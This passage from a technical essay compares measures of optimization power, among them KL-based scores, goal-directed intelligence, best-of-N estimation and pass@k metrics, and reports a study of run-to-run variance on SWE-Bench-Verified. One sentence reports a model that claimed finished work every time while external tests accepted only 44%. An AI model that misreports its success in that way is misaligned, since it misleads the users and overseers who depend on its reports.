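Only the unit, a, remains to be chosen, and it can depend on the default distribution and the utilities. One choice is to divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities. In the three-outcome case, the default's expected utility is 7/3, so the sure middle outcome scores (3 − 7/3)/4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default gives standard scores of 0.39 and −0.20. A formula adapted from a 2012 proposal of Altair's divides by the default's expected utility instead, which gives the fractional increase over the default. It breaks the third requirement, because adding 100 to every utility shrinks the sure outcome's score from 0.29 to less than 0.01.

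MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the result as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets the first six requirements, though a cleverly chosen unit might still yield one. This is discouraging for someone hoping to found a mathematical theory of optimization, but it should bother an evaluator much less, because rescaled expected utility is easy to estimate from runs. An evaluator can subtract the default's average utility from the utility of each run, then take the mean of the differences.

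Some readers would rather give up the link to expected utility. One of them imagined a person who wants as much income as possible and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth requirement gives it the higher score, though the robbery is surely harder. Someone suggested in reply that we may only want to credit useful optimization, which would exclude a difficult crime that makes little money. The disagreement is about what strength means. Someone who fears what a system could do has reason to care about difficulty, regardless of how much the system gains.

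### The least disturbance that does as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that keeps the first five requirements and drops linearity. It scores a system by the smallest change to the default distribution that would have produced an equally good result on average.

The size of a change is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/R(x))

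If outcomes follow P, this divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects R compared with someone who expects P. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone thinks it lands heads three quarters of the time. Heads surprises them by 0.42 bits and tails by 2 bits, an average of 1.21 bits. Someone who knows the coin is fair is surprised by 1 bit every time, so the divergence is 0.21 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it isn't symmetric. If the coin lands heads three quarters of the time and the person thinks it is fair, the divergence is 0.19 bits.

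For a system with distribution Q that does better than the default P, Garrabrant's score is

score = the minimum of D(P‖R) over all R whose expected utility is at least that of Q.

In the three-outcome case, the sure middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. The smallest change that matches it moves a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best, leaving probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The score is the divergence, 0.14 bits. The system made a much larger change by ruling out two of the three outcomes, but the score doesn't count the excess.

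A system that does worse than the default gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would raise its distribution's expected utility to the default's. The gamble has an expected utility of 2, compared with the default's 7/3, and scores −0.02 bits, so the two systems are now in the right order.

The direction of the divergence matters a lot on hard tasks. In MacDermott's example, the room would be tidy one time in 2,048 without the robot. With the formula as given, a robot that succeeds half the time scores 0.99 bits, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores just under 10, and a perfect one scores infinity. These scores mostly reflect how rarely the robot fails. If the room had a one in a billion chance of being tidy without the robot, the first two scores would barely change. Using D(R‖P) instead of D(P‖R) gives 11 bits for the perfect robot and 4.5 for the one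 that succeeds half the time, which seems closer to what people want from a measure of strength. Garrabrant's idea allows for this, since KL divergence was only one possible way to measure disturbance.

Because Garrabrant's score is not linear, no set of scores for individual outcomes will average to it, so a single run has no score of its own. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information. An evaluator has to estimate the system's expected utility from repeated runs before calculating the score. Anyone who sees one tidy room and treats that outcome as certain will get an infinite score from the original formula.

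### How rare is a policy this good?

For rating a plan instead of a final outcome, Yudkowsky had already suggested asking how improbable such a high expected utility is among all possible plans:

score(π) = −log₂ P(a randomly chosen policy has expected utility at least as high as π's)

Here π is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. If 4 out of 1,024 equally weighted policies have at least as much expected utility as π, then π scores 8 bits. Luck in a particular run doesn't affect the score, though it can affect the estimate of π's expected utility. The lottery winner, for example, scores 0 bits for choosing the winning ticket, because every ticket had the same expected value.

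Armstrong tried a version in which the candidates are all possible mixtures of outcomes, weighted evenly. In the three-outcome case, a quarter of all mixtures have an expected utility of at least 3, so the sure middle outcome scores 2 bits. Two thirds have an expected utility of at least 2, so the gamble scores 0.58 bits. This version also ranks the two correctly. Armstrong rejected it because achieving the best outcome with certainty scores infinity, since that is a single point among infinitely many mixtures. If a gamble's score also had to be the average of its outcomes' scores, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst would beat a certain second-best outcome. One reader answered that no real system is certain of anything, and that there was no reason to expect the scores to average here. Both points seem right, and the absurd result comes from combining two methods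 that were not meant to be used together.

A harder question is how to weight the policies. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, weights them by simplicity. Let K(π) be the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out policy π. Kosoy's measure, which she calls goal-directed intelligence, is

g = K(shortest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(goal) − cost of the assumed environment.

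The penalty for the environment is a KL divergence from a standard prior, which gives simple worlds higher probability, to the beliefs under which the policy does well. The evaluator picks the goal and environment that together make g largest. If no program shorter than 5,000 bits can match a policy, its goal takes 300 bits to describe, and the penalty for its environment is 700 bits, then g is 4,000 bits for that goal and environment.

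The two subtractions keep the bottle cap from getting a high g. Describing a goal made to fit a behaviour takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, so g is near zero. A high g requires a simple goal that only complicated policies achieve.

If the goal and the environment are fixed, Kosoy's measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies in place of outcomes. Suppose each policy has a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is its length. The shortest policy that does well enough then accounts for much of the total weight of all such policies, so minus the logarithm of that total is roughly the shortest policy's length.

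Program length alone is not enough, because a very short program can describe an exhaustive search that, given unlimited time, will match many clever policies. Kosoy therefore also defined a version that penalizes the use of time and memory. It counts the resources used to produce the policy separately from those used to run it, just as training a network is separate from using it. This answers Tyler's earlier objection that exhaustive search is rated too highly. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for a task in general, so evaluators can't calculate g for a real agent from its runs.

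### Averaging over situations

We can also average over different environments, as well as over runs of the same puzzle. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its expected reward in every computable environment. Each environment has weight 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count most. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* argues that this is attractive because an agent whose strategy works most of the time shouldn't lose credit if it happens to fail in the actual world. The essay also points out that the measure always uses reward as the goal, so an agent that pursues something else can seem unintelligent. For example, an agent that is excellent at making paperclips would score badly if the reward were for making staples.

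Such an average depends heavily on its weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment, one can design the reference computer, which defines program length, so that this environment alone determines almost the entire score. Weighting environments equally doesn't help either. Hibbard showed that every agent gets the same average reward over all finite environments of a given size that never return to an earlier state, because in those environments, taken together, the past carries no information about the future.

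Weighting can also make a score more sensitive to luck. Legg and Hutter's measure usually gives more weight to early rewards than to later ones, and to simple environments than to complex ones. Hibbard noted that a few lucky early choices in simple environments may then count for more than good choices in very hard ones. An expected score averages out this luck in principle, but an estimate from a handful of runs will still reflect it, mostly through the early rewards and simple environments that have the most weight.

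Altair's toolbox measures how many bits a system gains between its starting state and its final state, then subtracts a baseline, which is the average gain over a set of possible starting states. For example, going from position 5 of the puzzle to position 8 gains 2 bits. If the average gain is 0.5 bits, the run scores 1.5 bits. The subtraction is useful for systems that tend to improve without help, since a run that gains only the average amount scores zero.

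### Orderings or utilities

Most of these alternatives need utilities, and Altair has argued that a theory of optimization should do without them. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), optimization occurs whenever a system's state moves up some ordering. A space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater is an example, and so is evolution. Neither has preferences, let alone degrees of preference. In Altair's account, utilities are for choosing between uncertain prospects, which agents have to do but optimizers in general do not. An agent is a special kind of optimizer, and it makes sense to understand the general kind first.

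According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists in the 1930s also tried to do without measurable amounts of utility, because they associated them with an outdated psychology of pleasure. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to represent strength of preference through choices between gambles, without making any claim about pleasure. This required more than a ranking of sure outcomes, because such a ranking doesn't determine the trade-offs between gambles.

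Altair's argument works for the deterministic systems it describes, in which each starting state has exactly one future and no final outcome is a gamble. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that most environments that matter are random as far as anyone can tell, and that comparing agents in them requires numbers. Altair agrees that agents need numbers for this purpose. If the states rank A, B, C, D, E from worst to best, we can't compare a 30% chance of B and 70% chance of D with a 40% chance of A and 60% chance of E without deciding how much better E is than D.

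An evaluator with many varied runs is in the same position as Altair's agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, on which MacDermott also worked, starts from utilities too. I think utilities are the right starting point whenever the evaluator can say, at least roughly, how valuable the outcomes are. When nobody can, average bits are still useful, as long as the evaluator remembers that the default distribution then determines how much each outcome counts relative to the others.

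An evaluator can compare systems whose results vary between runs using only the ordering of outcomes, by choosing a percentile. The evaluator sorts each system's results from worst to best and compares the results at that percentile. At the 10th percentile, the steady solver is at position 7 and the erratic one is at 5. At the 90th, the steady solver is still at 7 and the erratic one is at 8. The 2024 essay considers this method for the successive states of a single long run, and it also works across separate runs. A low percentile suits someone who needs a dependable result, and a high one suits someone who can try many times and keep the best.

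## Inferring hidden strength from one outcome or several

Trying many times and keeping the best result is a way to use a weak system, but it can also describe how strong a system is. Suppose a solver does as well as the best of N outcomes drawn from the default distribution. With N = 1 it does no better than the default, and with N = 1,000 it matches the best of a thousand default attempts. N measures only how good the results are, and the solver may produce them by a method quite different from repeated sampling.

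A reader of Armstrong's 2012 criticisms of the bit score proposed this best-of-N model and used it to estimate a system's strength from the observed outcome. The evaluator treats N as unknown and calculates how likely that outcome would be under each value of N. The resulting estimate comes with a margin of error, which a realised score lacks.

### Estimating N

Let V be the default share of outcomes worse than the one achieved. If outcomes vary continuously, so that ties never happen, a single default draw is equally likely to have any V between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a V below v only if all N draws do, so

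P(V ≤ v) = v^N.

This is the Beta(N, 1) distribution. Its mean is N/(N + 1), which is also the chance that the system beats one fresh default run. N is therefore the system's odds of winning, so a best-of-8 system beats the default eight times in nine. N can be any positive number, including a fraction below 1. A system with N = 1/2 loses to the default two times in three.

We call −ln V the shortfall. It is 0 for the best possible outcome, 0.69 for the median one, and larger for worse ones. The shortfall exceeds t exactly when V is below e^(−t), which has probability e^(−Nt), so it follows an exponential distribution with rate N and mean 1/N.

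This makes N easy to estimate. The density of V is N·V^(N−1), so if n independent runs have a total shortfall of S, their joint likelihood is

N^n · e^(−(N−1)S).

The logarithm of this is n ln N − (N − 1)S. Its slope with respect to N is n/N − S, which is zero when

N = n/S.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of N, the value that makes the record most probable, is the number of runs divided by their total shortfall. A run's shortfall is the negative natural logarithm of the fraction of default outcomes it beats. If three runs beat 90%, 80% and 95% of default outcomes, their shortfalls are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051, which total 0.380. The estimate is 3/0.380 = 7.9, or 3.0 bits after taking the base-2 logarithm.

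With a single excellent run, the estimate almost equals the realised score. For example, an outcome that scores 10 bits gives an estimate of 9.999 bits. Near the top of the ranking, the shortfall nearly equals the default chance of doing at least as well, so log₂ N is close to minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance, which is Yudkowsky's formula. This derivation seems to justify the formula better than its analogy with entropy does, because it makes the score an estimate of something that would persist across runs.

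The realised score and the estimate disagree for poor results. An outcome that beats only a quarter of the default outcomes has a realised score of 0.42 bits, but the estimate is N = 0.72, or −0.47 bits. The negative estimate is right because the system did worse than a typical default run.

### How much one run can tell

N times the shortfall always has the same distribution, an exponential with a mean of 1, whatever N is. The error in bits is therefore the same for weak systems and strong ones. It depends only on the number of runs:

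| Runs | Average overestimate (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Width of 95% interval (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.85 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.6 |

After one outcome that scores 10 bits, the 95% interval for N runs from 26 to about 3,800, a factor of nearly 150. In bits, the interval runs from 4.7 to 11.9, a width of 7.2, and most of it lies below the estimate. This is because a moderately strong system sometimes gets a superb result from one lucky draw, whereas a very strong system rarely gets a mediocre result, since all its draws would have to be mediocre.

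The same lopsidedness makes N itself awkward to report. The one-run estimate of N has an infinite average over all the runs a system might have, because the few luckiest runs have shortfalls so close to zero. With n > 1 runs, the average is finite but too high by a factor of n/(n − 1). In bits, the one-run estimate is too high by 0.83 on average, which the evaluator can subtract.

Comparing two systems on one run each is just as risky. If one system takes the best of 16 default draws and the other takes the best of 8, each of the 24 draws is equally likely to be the best overall, so the stronger system wins with probability 16/24. The gap here is 1 bit, and the weaker system wins one time in three. It wins one time in nine when the gap is 3 bits, and about one time in a thousand when it is 10.

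Ten runs help a great deal, but how much depends on how the evaluator combines them. One-run estimates in bits are too high by 0.83 on average, and averaging ten of them doesn't remove this bias. After correcting for it, the average has a standard deviation of 0.58 bits, compared with 0.47 for the formula n/S, so averaging ten estimates is only about as precise as using the formula on six or seven runs. The formula is more precise because it averages the shortfalls before taking the logarithm.

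That order gives bad runs a lot of influence. If nine runs each beat all but a millionth of the default outcomes and a tenth lands at the median, the realised scores average 18 bits. The total shortfall is about 0.69, nearly all of it from the tenth run, so the pooled estimate is N = 14, or under 4 bits. This is correct if the system follows the model, because the best of even a hundred default draws would fall below the median only once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, so a median result practically rules out a large N. If the system doesn't follow the model, the estimate discards most of the evidence from the nine extraordinary runs.

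An evaluator who would rather report a probability distribution over N can start by treating every value of log₂ N as equally plausible. One 10-bit outcome then leaves an average belief of 9.2 bits, which is the estimate minus the 0.83-bit overestimate, and the 95% range is the same as before. (Results from similar systems would give a better starting point.)

### Three figures for the same optimizer

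The best-of-N model also shows how far apart the measures discussed so far can be when all of them are in bits and nobody has made a mistake. For a best-of-8 system with continuous outcomes, log₂ N is 3 bits. The expected score is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8)/ln 2 = 3.92 bits.

The KL divergence from the default distribution to the system's is ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. For N = 8, it is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits.

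| N | log₂ N | Expected score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 8.56 |

The expected score is higher than log₂ N because it includes the bits a random system would score by luck. This surplus is 1.44 bits at N = 1 and falls toward 0.83 bits as N grows. The KL divergence is lower than log₂ N because the system's outcomes still overlap with the default ones. A best-of-8 system, for example, lands outside the top eighth of outcomes in 34% of its runs. A system that always picked at random from the top eighth would have a divergence of exactly 3 bits.

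For large N, the three columns differ by nearly constant amounts, so they give the same ranking of strong best-of-N systems and similar gaps between them. But comparing values from different columns can mislead. One agent's KL divergence could differ by 2 bits from an identical agent's average score.

The KL formula ln N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the divergence, though earlier work had treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, which studies best-of-N for language models, where a model writes several answers and a reward function picks one. The bound is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The true divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit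 as N increases.

On the eight-state puzzle, a best-of-8 solver has a true divergence of 1.68 bits, close to the formula's 1.74. For a best-of-100 solver, the formula gives 5.2 bits, although no solver of that puzzle can exceed 3.

### Is a tail probability the right evidence?

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's measure repeats the error of p-values by using a tail probability, which includes better outcomes that never happened. The commenter wanted to compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by default only once in 1,024 runs.

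The example is correct, and the best-of-N likelihood makes exactly the comparison the commenter asked for. The density of V is 1 everywhere under the default, so N·V^(N−1) is also the likelihood ratio between a best-of-N system and no optimizer at all. For a 10-bit outcome it comes to:

| Supposed strength | Evidence from a 10-bit outcome |
|---|---|
| 7 bits | 113 to 1 in favour |
| 10 bits | 377 to 1 in favour |
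| 13 bits | 2.7 to 1 in favour |
| 14 bits | 546 to 1 against |
| 100 bits | odds against with over 10²⁶ digits |

The outcome is good evidence for an optimizer of about 10 bits and overwhelming evidence against one of 100 bits. The tail probability is still useful, because V is one minus that probability and is the only quantity from the run used to compute the likelihood. Reading 1 in 1,024 as the strength of the evidence overstates it, because even the best-fitting hypothesis gets odds of only 377 to 1.

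The commenter allowed that the original score might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits, and in the best-of-N model it does. If an optimizer's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, averaging the likelihood over that range gives odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of an optimizer after a 10-bit outcome. Each extra bit in the outcome doubles the odds, until the score approaches 100 bits.

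The odds also depend on what kind of optimizer the evaluator assumes. Statisticians face the same problem when they convert a p-value into evidence. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) describes a bound, due to Vovk and to Sellke and colleagues, on the likelihood of the null hypothesis relative to the alternative. When p is below about 0.37, this ratio is never less than −e·p·ln p. For a 10-bit result, where p = 1/1,024, the odds against chance are therefore at most 54 to 1. The alternative that reaches this bound would be a very erratic optimizer, with scores averaging 10 bits and a standard deviation of 10 bits. This hypothesis spreads its predictions so widely that a 10-bit result supports it only weakly.

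*Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (Dudbridge, 2023) fits the rival hypothesis to the data and then corrects for using the same data twice. When only a p-value is available, this leads to a rule of thumb of 10p, or odds of about 102 to 1 in this case. The same outcome can therefore give odds of 54, 102 or 377 to 1, depending on the rival hypothesis and the method, all below the 1,024 to 1 that the raw tail probability might suggest.

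### Ceilings

A perfect result has no worse-than-perfect neighbours above it, so it can't show how much further the system might have gone. On the eight-state puzzle, the best of N draws is position k with probability

(k/8)^N − ((k − 1)/8)^N,

a formula that Beirami and colleagues derived for any finite set of outcomes without ties. For a solver that finishes once at position 7, the probability is highest at N = 5.0. For one that finishes at position 8, the probability is 1 − (7/8)^N, which keeps rising as N grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

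The evaluator can still get a lower bound by ruling out every N that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. One solved puzzle rules out only N below 0.38, which tells the evaluator little because the default itself solves one puzzle in eight. Solving ten out of ten gives a lower bound of 10, or 3.3 bits, and solving a hundred out of a hundred gives only 26, or 4.7 bits. The extra ninety perfect runs add less than 1.5 bits, so the evaluator would do better to find a harder puzzle.

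Outcomes without a natural maximum can also have a ceiling if the evaluator knows the default only from a sample, as in the example of the hundred untidy rooms.

One remedy is to measure a strong system against a weaker one, which avoids having to estimate a very small default probability. If an amateur is best-of-8 relative to random play, and an expert is best-of-4 relative to the amateur, then the expert is best-of-32 relative to random play, because the best of four groups of eight is the best of all thirty-two. The bits add (3 + 2 = 5). But the reader who proposed the model pointed out that real systems follow it only roughly, and that even if both of these comparisons roughly fit the model, the comparison between the expert and random play may not. The expert's advantage over the amateur may come from moves that random play would never contain.

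### Weighting outcomes by utility

The same reader suggested instead multiplying each outcome's default probability by e^(λu), where u is the outcome's utility, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0 the system acts like the default, and a higher λ shifts more probability towards better outcomes. Maximising expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model gives the same distribution, and Beirami and colleagues describe this maximisation as the aim of many methods for training language models.

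In this model, the estimate of strength depends on the runs only through their average utility. Suppose the default utilities are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each unit of λ then raises the system's mean by the variance, which is 100. Runs that average 65 give an estimate of λ = 15/100 = 0.15, however widely the individual results are spread. An evaluator who trusts the utilities may like this property, because a system can't get credit for outcomes merely because they are rare.

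Weighting outcomes by e^(λu), where u is utility, fails when the default distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very high utilities falls more slowly than exponentially. For example, if utility is the profit from a business venture, the chance of making more than u might fall in proportion to 1/u². The factor e^(λu) grows faster than this chance shrinks, so the weights add up to infinity for every positive λ and can't be rescaled into probabilities. Best-of-N still works because it uses only the ranks of outcomes, and any N draws include a best one. The reader proposed fixing the exponential method by replacing utility in the exponent with V, the fraction of default outcomes that are no better. For large N, with λ set to N − 1, this gives the same distribution as best-of-N.

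A related difficulty shows up in sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a procedure that draws n outcomes and then picks one at random, with better ones exponentially more likely. It approximates the exponentially weighted distribution, with an error of at most

(standard deviation of e^(λu) / mean of e^(λu))²/n

in nats of KL divergence. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, three draws are enough to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 the guarantee takes more than 50,000. If the tail is heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite, the bound guarantees nothing for any number of draws.

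### Checking the fit

Geneticists use the best-of-N distribution for another purpose and have tested how well it fits. When they check hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for links to a disease, some p-values will be tiny by luck. The smallest of n independent p-values follows Beta(1, n), the mirror image of the distribution of V.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, took genetic data from about 3,000 people and randomly labelled half of them as patients. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded the smallest p-value among 359,491 markers each time. Because the markers are correlated, they behaved like about 216,000 independent ones. Similarly, if an AI agent drafts a thousand similar plans and picks the best, the effective number of independent plans would be well below a thousand.

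Dudbridge and Gusnanto also let the first parameter vary, although the model requires it to be 1, and found a best fit of 0.97. With so many repetitions, even this small gap was statistically significant, but the fitted curve still matched the data well. *Fast and efficient QTL mapper for thousands of molecular phenotypes* presents a program that finds genetic variants affecting molecular traits and routinely estimates both parameters. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* cautions that no theorem guarantees that correlation changes only the second parameter, and that assuming so can produce too many false positives.

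The same check works for optimizers. The evaluator fits a Beta distribution to 1 − V over many runs and examines its first parameter. A value well above 1 suggests a system that is more consistent than any best-of-N system. A value of 2, for example, would fit a system that always gets the second-best of its draws, perhaps because an opponent blocks the best one. A value well below 1 suggests a system that relies on rare, very good outcomes.

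A simple check is enough to show that best-of-N does not fit the steady solver, which always finishes at position 7. No value of N gives position 7 a probability above 28%, so a best-of-N system would finish there ten times in a row in less than one of every 390,000 sets of ten runs. A single run would not have shown this, because each possible outcome is consistent with some value of N.

### The gambler

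Consider a system that lands somewhere in the top millionth of outcomes in 1% of its runs and acts at random in the rest. Its lucky runs score at least 19.9 bits, and 21.4 on average. Its other runs average 1.44 bits, as any random system does with continuous outcomes. Its expected score is

0.01 × 21.4 + 0.99 × 1.44 = 1.64 bits,

which is below the 2.16 bits of a steady best-of-2 system.

An evaluator who sees only a lucky run will badly overestimate the gambler's strength. If the outcome is just inside the top millionth, the estimate is N = 1,000,000, with a 95% interval from about 25,000 to 3.7 million. The interval is wide, but it accounts only for luck under the best-of-N model, not for the chance that the model is wrong.

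A single run does little to settle whether a system is the gambler or a real best-of-a-million expert. The outcome is about 368,000 times as likely from the expert as by chance, and 10,000 times as likely from the gambler. That favours the expert by 37 to 1, but if gamblers are 37 times as common as experts, the two explanations are equally probable. A second run would almost certainly settle the question, because the gambler will probably produce an ordinary result, which is practically impossible for the expert.

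With more runs, the result depends on how they are combined. In a typical record with one lucky run and nine random ones, the realised scores average 3.4 bits, about twice the gambler's expected score. The nine random runs have a total shortfall of about 9, to which the lucky run adds almost nothing, so the pooled estimate is N = 10/9, or 0.15 bits. In the 90% of ten-run records that contain no lucky run, the gambler looks exactly like the default.

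Describing this system requires two numbers, the share of runs in which it is lucky and how good those runs are, so a single value of N is not enough. An evaluator can include both in the likelihood, but estimating a share of 1% takes hundreds of runs.

Whether the gambler is really weaker than best-of-2 depends on how someone uses it. The gambler is nearly useless to a user who gets one attempt. But if the user can try a hundred times and recognise a top result, the gambler has a 63% chance of reaching the top millionth at least once, compared with 0.02% for best-of-2.

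## Success rates over repeated trials

Like the gambler, many AI agents are worth much more to a user who can retry. The difference is easiest to see on tasks that an evaluator scores as pass or fail, such as a bug fix that either passes the project's tests or doesn't. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, and that the runs are independent. Then:

- pass@1 = p is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
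- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k = p^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

An agent with p = 0.9 almost never fails five times in a row, so its pass@5 is 99.999%. Its pass^5 is only 59%.

Pass@1, the chance p that a single run passes, measures typical performance. A failure scores 0 bits and a success scores log₂(1/q), where q is the default chance of passing, so the expected score is p · log₂(1/q). On any one task, the expected score ranks agents in the same order as pass@1.

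Pass@k measures what an agent can achieve with retries, which suits a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check it. Pass^k measures dependability, which suits a company whose agent has to handle the same kind of refund correctly for every customer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing the metric whose definition of failure is closest to failure in actual use.

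Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. A user who makes five attempts and can't tell the good ones from the bad has to pick one at random, so their chance of success is only pass@1. The agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for a check. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a model submitted finished work every time, but an external test accepted only 44% of it.

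### Estimating the rates

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate these rates from c successes in m runs. The obvious method is to substitute the observed rate, c/m, for p in the formulas. With one success in ten runs, that gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The standard estimator gives 0.50. It takes every possible group of k runs from the record and counts the share that contain at least one success:

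pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ten runs contain 252 groups of five, and 126 of those leave out the one success, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. For pass^k, the estimator counts the groups that consist entirely of successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(m, k)

These estimators are unbiased because any five of the ten runs are themselves five independent attempts. Each group of five gives the right answer on average, so the average over all the groups does too. The obvious method is biased because 1 − (1 − p)⁵ flattens as p rises, so a record with too few successes lowers the estimate by more than a record with too many raises it. If p is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, but the obvious method averages 0.35 across many sets of ten runs.

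The unbiased estimate of 0.50 can still be the worse guess for a particular record. If p is 0.1, 0.41 happens to be exactly right for the record with one success, and 0.50 is too high. The unbiased estimator offsets this by giving 0, which is too low, on the 35% of records with no successes.

For pass^k, the obvious method is biased upward instead. With five successes in ten runs, it estimates pass^5 as 0.03, while the unbiased method gives 1/252, or 0.004. Neither rate has an unbiased estimator when k is larger than the number of runs, m, so an unbiased estimate for ten attempts requires at least ten runs.

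Evaluators calculate these rates for each task in a benchmark and then average over the tasks. Two agents with the same average pass@1 can differ in pass@5 and pass^5, depending on how their successes are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 of 50%. An agent that solves every task half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

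A model's pass^k alone doesn't determine its typical performance. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts, which is its pass^5. Its pass@1 could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the remaining questions, to 91%, if every question is equally hard for it.

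### Sixty thousand attempts

Most papers on AI agents run the agent once per task and report the share of tasks solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how reliable this figure is on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, where automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They combined three open-weight language models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations through the benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

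Six of the twelve combinations show the pattern. The figures are percentages of tasks solved in one benchmark run:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 | 32.4 |
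| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 | 21.4 |

For each of the twelve, the highest run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest. A two-point improvement measured from one run of the old agent and one of the new may therefore reflect only chance variation between runs.

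Success rates over repeated attempts show how much an agent's results on the same task vary by chance. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts per task, it therefore succeeds every time on 15.5% of tasks, fails every time on 47.1%, and gets mixed results on the other 37.4%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%, so the tasks clearly differ greatly in difficulty for this agent. Devstral-2 on nano-agent is more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which leaves 27.1% of tasks with mixed results.

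Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails add no noise to a benchmark run, so the standard deviation for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym is 1.5 percentage points. It would be 2.1 if all 500 tasks were equally hard for the agent.

(The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. Its results section gives the same figure as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The second description must be the correct one, since DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym already has 37.4 points between its pass^5 and its pass@5.)

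### How small differences grow

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next word, so in theory every run should be identical. In practice the runs still varied, and in all six pairs of settings the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the usual temperature, though ten runs are too few to establish that it is larger. The remaining randomness comes from the computing system, which rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

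Temperature 0 also changed what was being measured, as Miller had warned. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent, while Devstral-2 barely moved.

A single different word matters because a language model chooses each word based on everything before it. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0, with nearly all of the work still to come in both cases.

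In one example, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the same issue in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

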